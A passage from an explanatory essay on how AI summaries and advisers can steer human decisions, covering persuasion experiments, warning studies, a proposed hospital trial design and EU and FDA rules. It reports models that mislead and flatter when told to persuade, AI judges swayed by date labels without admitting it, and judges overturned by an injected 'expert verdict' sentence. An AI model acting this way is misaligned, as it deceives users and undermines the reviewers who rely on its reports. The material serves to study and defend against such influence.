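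This does not mean that misleading with the truth is rare in general. The instructions expressly allowed the AI to state falsehoods, so it had no reason to avoid them. A less important reason is that in about half of the conversations the persuader argued for the correct answer and had no need to mislead. Even if all 51 cases came from the other half, the share there would be only about 3%.

The questions also made falsehoods hard to avoid. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, and the participant has to say when it reached half its final size. The answer is day 9, but some persuaders had to argue for day 5. They could truthfully say that day 5 is halfway through the ten days, but they would have to say something false about doubling to defend the answer against a follow-up question. The AI gave up in 54% of these conversations. An adviser that favours one side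 of a judgment call doesn't have this problem, because it can defend its side indefinitely with true statements.

Models may also differ in how they mislead. When arguing for wrong answers to the same questions, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 66%, while both made false statements in nearly all of them. Misleading statements and flattery were both associated with successful persuasion, after adjustment for the other features of the conversation. These are correlations, and a persuader may well flatter someone who has already begun to agree. If flattery does persuade, an adviser could become both more pleasant to use and better at steering users.

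### What an agreement of 0.36 means

The count of 51 depends on a label that people apply inconsistently. Before using the model, two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of conversations, and Jones and colleagues compared their labels on 140 of them. They measured agreement with kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

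Kappa is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was 0.36 for misleading statements and between 0.48 and 0.86 for every other category, with a median of 0.62. Misleading statements also had the lowest agreement when a model did the judging.

Suppose two judges read 100 conversations and each labels 37 of them misleading. If they applied the labels at random, they would agree on about 53 conversations (0.37² + 0.63² = 0.53). If they actually agree on 70, most of that agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.36.

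In this example, both judges label the same 22 conversations misleading, and each labels another 15 that the other considers fine, so each agrees with about six in ten of the other's labels. With a kappa of 0.62 and the same number of labels, each would agree with about three in four. A hospital that asked two reviewers to find misleading summaries would therefore get noticeably different lists, and could not easily tell which was right.

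With 140 conversations, the estimate of 0.36 has a margin of error of roughly 0.16. The figure for false statements is between 0.48 and 0.86, so the gap between the two could be large or fairly small. The direction of the gap is expected, since judges can look up a false statement but not a misleading implication. An ordinary user is in a worse position than these judges, who knew the correct answer and which answer the persuader had to defend.

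### Warnings about one-sided output

If users can't recognise steering, a company or regulator could warn them in advance that a model might steer them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two studies with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants rated their opinion on a political question from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to change it. One study, with 1,992 people, used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy. The other, with 1,216, used the newer Grok 4.5 and covered 15 topics.

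The general warning described slant fairly, explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". In the second study, another group read a specific warning, which added that this particular model had instructions to argue for a stated position.

| Warning | Reduction in opinion change, in points (95% interval) |
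|---|---|
| General, housing policy | 1.81 (0.74 to 2.89) |
| General, 15 topics | 3.23 (−0.04 to 6.51) |
| Specific, 15 topics | 3.50 (0.06 to 6.93) |

Warning people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference compared with a general warning (*p* = 0.86), but the study was too small to rule out an advantage of about 3 points for either. If the two work equally well, the general warning is easier to use because a company can attach it to every conversation, while a specific warning requires somebody to know about the hidden goal and disclose it.

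Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings removed 48.1% of the persuasion, or 45.9% counting only the general warning. They calculated a percentage for each topic and averaged the percentages. Their average reduction in points suggests a smaller effect. It was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change among people who saw no warning. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the studies differently.

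Another problem works in the opposite direction. The model nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even when nobody tries to persuade them. Some of the 8.42 points may therefore not be due to persuasion. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the persuasion than estimated. The warnings clearly helped, but "about half" is less certain than the published interval of 36.8% to 59.5% suggests.

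In research described by Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. Suggestions that favoured one side shifted the writers' opinions without their noticing, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. One possible reason is that a suggested phrase looks like the writer's own argument once she accepts it, so she doesn't argue back as she could with an opponent in a debate. A doctor who edits an AI-drafted note may be more like these writers than like people debating housing policy.

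Neither of Orchinik and Rand's studies tested whether warnings also make people ignore good information. Every participant talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, so no one had the chance to wrongly discount advice from a balanced or reliable model. Trust in generative AI in general fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). That is mildly reassuring, but how much people trust AI often doesn't match how much they use its advice.

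The political questions were judgment calls, so someone who changed her mind less after a warning may have resisted manipulation, or she may have dismissed an argument that deserved some weight. Warnings could make people less accurate when the AI is right, as general hedges did.

A warned doctor who reads the favourable summary of the stroke trial could likewise discount the 40% fall in strokes along with the word "convenient". Researchers could measure this side effect by showing the same warning before both a balanced summary and a slanted one. A useful warning would reduce the effect of the slant without much changing how doctors respond to the balanced summary.

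## Testing whether a system in use is shifting judgments

Doctors' accounts reveal little about whether an AI tool is influencing them, so a hospital that wants to know has to run an experiment. For example, a hypothetical tool might summarise a patient's record just before a doctor decides whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents strokes but makes bleeding more likely. One record might mention high blood pressure and an earlier stroke, which favour the drug, and a bleeding ulcer and two recent falls, which count against it. The summaries are accurate, but the company that sells the tool has given the model a standing instruction to "highlight opportunities for stroke prevention". The experiment would test whether this instruction leads doctors to prescribe the drug more often.

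A hospital can test in three stages whether an instruction to the model shifts doctors' judgments. First it compares summaries written with and without the instruction, then it runs a trial in which doctors read them, and finally it randomises which version doctors see in their ordinary work.

### Why one decision can't reveal influence

Suppose a doctor reads a summary that the tool wrote with the instruction, and then prescribes. The instruction changed her decision if she would not have prescribed after reading the summary written without it. But she has read only one version, and showing her the other afterwards doesn't help, because by then she knows the patient and has made up her mind. If Y(1) is her decision with the instruction and Y(0) is her decision without it, the effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), and one of the two is always missing.

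Comparing many decisions avoids this problem. If each doctor reads a randomly chosen version, the two groups will have much the same mix of cautious and keen doctors and of simple and difficult patients. Each group then does roughly what the other would have done with the same version. If 60% prescribe in one group and 50% in the other, the instruction raised prescribing by about 10 percentage points.

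That figure is a net effect. The instruction might have changed 10 decisions in 100, all toward the drug, or in principle as many as 90, with 50 toward the drug and 40 away from it.

### Comparing the texts

In the first stage, the hospital runs 500 past records through the tool twice, once with the instruction and once without, and changes nothing else. It scores both sets of summaries for slant, using formulas like those in JANUS for selection, emphasis, order and wording. It should also summarise each record twice under identical settings, because a model's summaries of the same record vary from run to run, and so will their scores.

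A positive result would show that the instruction tilts the text, but not that any doctor responds to the tilt. The shifts in JANUS were small enough that many doctors might not respond.

A null result would show that the instruction makes no difference to these scores. The tool could still have a default slant, which this comparison can't detect. The hospital can look for other influences by changing one condition at a time, such as the order of entries in the record or the wording of the doctor's request. Whenever the company updates the tool, the hospital can also compare the old and new models on the same records. That comparison takes a few hours of computing and doesn't require doctors to take part.

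### A trial with doctors as readers

In the second stage, doctors read randomly assigned versions of past patients' summaries and decide whether to prescribe. The summaries should be a random sample of the tool's output, not extreme examples like those in the purchase experiment.

The number of decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prescribing rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when the wording has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. To detect a shift from 50% to 60%, the trial needs 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 decisions in each group. A shift from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800, because the difference is squared and a shift one-fifth as large needs about 25 times as many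 decisions.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each doctor makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the trial needs more decisions by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 20 decisions per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9:

| Shift in prescribing | Independent decisions per group | Decisions per group at 20 per doctor | Doctors per group |
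|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 1,117 | 56 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 28,400 | 1,420 |

This factor applies when each doctor reads only one version. If every doctor reads ten summaries of each version, her general readiness to prescribe affects both groups equally and cancels out. The requirement then falls to about 0.9 times the original figure, so 35 doctors in total, rather than 112, could detect the 10-point shift. But a doctor who sees both versions may notice the difference or carry a habit from one to the other, and either could shrink the gap.

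A positive result would show that the instruction changes the text enough to alter professional decisions, at least in written cases. Doctors in the trial can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, so the effect in the clinic might be smaller.

The meaning of a null result depends on the size of the trial. With 385 independent decisions in each group, the 95% interval extends about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a trial that found no difference would rule out a 10-point shift but not a 5-point one. The hospital should therefore decide before the trial what size of shift would matter. Even a 2-point shift would amount to 1,000 prescriptions a year in a hospital group that makes 50,000 of these decisions annually.

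### Randomising the summaries in ordinary use

In the third stage, the tool randomly picks one of the two versions for each patient. Doctors work as usual, with the full record and the patient in front of them, and the hospital counts prescriptions. An ethics committee would need to approve this, because a patient's treatment may depend on the random choice. The case for approval is fairly good if both versions are accurate and nobody knows which leads to better decisions. Planted errors could not be tested this way, because it would be irresponsible to show a doctor false information about a real patient.

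Ordinary use also produces enough decisions for a test. If the hospital group randomised by patient, it would need about 17,600 decisions in total to detect a two-point shift. At 200 decisions each working day, that would take 88 working days, whereas a trial on paper would have to recruit hundreds of doctors.

Some doctors won't open the summary. If half of all doctors skip it, a 10-point effect among readers becomes a 5-point effect overall, and the trial needs about four times as many decisions to detect it. The hospital should still analyze every patient in their randomly assigned group, because doctors who read summaries may differ from those who don't.

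A positive result would show that the company's instruction is changing the treatment patients receive, but not which version is better for patients. To find that out, the hospital could track strokes and bleeds, but these are much rarer than prescriptions, so this would take far longer.

A null result with a narrow confidence interval would suggest that the instruction has little effect on how often doctors prescribe. If the paper trial had found an effect, something in ordinary work, such as checking the record, would probably be offsetting the slant. But the result would apply only to the difference between these two versions, and both might lead doctors to prescribe more often than they would with no summary. A third group without summaries could test that, though the comparison would mix the effect of slant with the effect of having less information at hand.

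### What to count as neutral

If doctors prescribe the drug 60% of the time after reading one version of the summary and 50% after the other, the first may be raising the rate or the second may be lowering it. Removing the company's instruction doesn't produce a neutral summary, because every summary puts something first and has some tone. To say which version is slanted, the hospital has to choose among several possible definitions of neutral.

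One standard for emphasis in a summary is to keep the proportions of the source. If 70% of the relevant text in a record concerns reasons for caution, so should 70% of the summary. Software can check this easily, but length is a poor guide to importance. A two-week admission after a fall may fill 30 pages while a stroke nine years ago takes up one line, though the stroke may matter more to the decision. The record may also contain loaded language about the patient, which a summary faithful to its source would preserve.

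Another method is to have several doctors summarise the same records and check whether the tool's summary falls within their range. If ten doctors devote between 45% and 65% of their text to reasons for prescribing, a tool that devotes 80% looks unusual. This method takes clinical relevance into account, but it is expensive, and the doctors may share a bias. Neurologists, who treat strokes, might write different summaries from gastroenterologists, who treat bleeding ulcers, so the panel should include both.

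Swapping the options avoids the need for a neutral text. If a doctor is choosing between two anticoagulants, the hospital can give the tool a comparison of them, then the same comparison with the names exchanged. If the tool describes the drug with fewer bleeds more favourably under one name than under the other, it favours a name. The coin flips in Anthropic's trial with analysts relied on a similar symmetry. But the method works only when the options can be swapped. "Prescribe" and "wait" can't be, because different facts support them, and a tool that always favoured action over waiting would pass every swap between two drugs.

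The last candidate is a rule that every summary must give the main reasons for and against, and say what it left out. A doctor can see at a glance whether a summary does this, but not whether the list of omissions is complete. If nine considerations favour the drug and one weak one counts against it, giving each side equal space can also mislead the doctor by making a clear case look doubtful.

For the anticoagulant tool, the range of doctors' summaries is probably the best baseline, since the options can't be swapped and page counts are a poor measure of importance. But the hospital may not need a baseline to act. It could reasonably object to a company's instruction that moves prescribing by five points, whichever version is closer to neutral.

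### Language models as judges of slant

The hospital would probably have another language model screen the summaries, as JANUS did, because there are thousands, too many to read by hand. These judges are themselves sensitive to framing. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better of two texts and give a reason, after adding a line about when each text was written. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and in 42 when the labels were swapped. Neither model ever mentioned a label in its reasons.

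*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), covered six models. On short stories, swapping the dates shifted choices by 9 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 71 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in about half of their reasons on factual questions (46% and 57%) but in almost none on stories (0% and 5%), even though the date still shifted their choices by about 30 points.

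A date can be evidence, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be outdated. A shift on factual questions therefore isn't necessarily a fault, but a shift on stories is harder to defend. In both cases, the judge's failure to mention the date is a problem, because someone reading its reasons can't discount the date's influence. Labels about who wrote the text usually mattered less. In the 2025 tests, labelling the author an expert instead of unknown shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, but several other source labels shifted choices by only three to five points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

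An AI judge can still be swayed when it is able to check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code and query databases to check whether another AI agent had completed its task. They added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. This sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge otherwise got right. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed.

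These judges often had decisive evidence against the expert's verdict, which would normally deserve some weight. In between two-thirds and three-quarters of the overturned verdicts from the two Claude models, the judge had already stated the right conclusion in its own words. Another AI judge made that classification, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Two of the four judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, are much newer than the models in the label experiments, which suggests that the weakness has not disappeared as models have improved.

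Adding a sentence that asserted a certain fault in the work shifted the judge's assessment far more than adding one that asked it to check for that fault. A hospital should therefore not tell its screening model that a summary is suspect. It should also remove company names, version labels and earlier verdicts, show the model each pair of summaries in both orders, and keep only the verdicts that are the same in both. Narrow tasks, such as matching each sentence to a fact in the record, are safer than broad ones.

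None of these experiments tested whether a slanted summary sways the judge assessing it. That seems possible, since a judge that reads "bleeding was uncommon" might accept the description just as a doctor would. The hospital can test this by mixing in deliberately slanted summaries and counting how many the judge flags.

Even a good judge will raise many false alarms if slanted summaries are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are slanted, and the judge catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 40 slanted summaries and 95 ordinary ones, so only about 30% of its flags will be right. Screening can help staff choose which summaries to read, but the trials with doctors are still needed.

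### What European law asks

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* uses the European Commission's guidelines to explain the ban's conditions. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone else, such as a patient whose doctor was influenced. The company need not have intended to manipulate anyone.

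The ban would probably not apply to the anticoagulant tool. The guidelines suggest that it does not cover a system that is transparent and gives accurate information, even if the system appeals to emotions. A company that hid its instruction might struggle to call the tool transparent, but significant harm would still be hard to show. If the drug prevents more strokes than it causes serious bleeds, as in the invented stroke trial, a regulator could hardly call extra prescriptions harmful overall. The third stage of the test could at least provide evidence that decisions had changed, though not for any particular patient.

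A second provision, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers human oversight of systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and disregard it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The later date applies to medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public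 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A summary tool may not be high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, a system has no safety function if its only purpose is something like user assistance or service efficiency, and a company could describe summarising that way. The tool could still be high-risk if it were itself a medical device that needed outside assessment.

Where the duty does apply, compliance will be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle requirements such as awareness of automation bias. A doctor who knows that people over-rely on AI still can't see which fact a summary has played down, so an on-screen warning wouldn't help the doctor find it, though a company might argue that the warning is enough.

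### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks

Under American law, regulation of the tool depends on whether it is a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists four criteria that software must meet to fall outside device regulation. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support recommendations to a health professional, and must enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

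The anticoagulant tool could well meet the first three criteria. The FDA lists software that summarizes patient information as an example that meets the third, while software that gives a specific directive fails it. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer descriptions to instructions, though a description can be slanted too.

For the independent review, the FDA recommends that software explain its logic in plain language, point out missing data and base its recommendations on inputs "that do not omit material information". The last condition comes closest to addressing slant, but it applies only to the inputs. The tool receives the whole record, so it may meet this condition even though its summary mentions the ulcer last and in four words. The FDA also advises developers to prioritise the information most relevant to the decision. That is sensible, but developers must decide what is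 most relevant, and their choice can introduce slant.

A slanted but accurate summary could therefore pass. If the tool links each sentence to the record, a doctor can review the basis for everything it says. The test concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so it doesn't depend on whether she follows the links. If the summary makes no explicit recommendation, it is unclear what basis she would review. The guidance discusses automation bias only as errors of commission and omission, mainly to explain why software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion.

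Telling a model to stay within the FDA's limits may not be enough either. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two models to support clinicians' judgment without issuing directives, then asked them about emergencies such as cardiac arrest. GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in all of its responses and Llama 3 in 52%. The researchers considered all the advice clinically appropriate, though their table lists aspirin as Llama 3's suggestion for an opioid overdose. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a hospital would have to test whether they do.

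Neither the EU provisions nor the FDA's criteria require anyone to measure whether a tool changes decisions, but a hospital could ask for this when it buys one. The contract could require the company to disclose the tool's standing instructions, let the hospital rerun old records through the tool after every update, and include an option to show doctors different versions at random.
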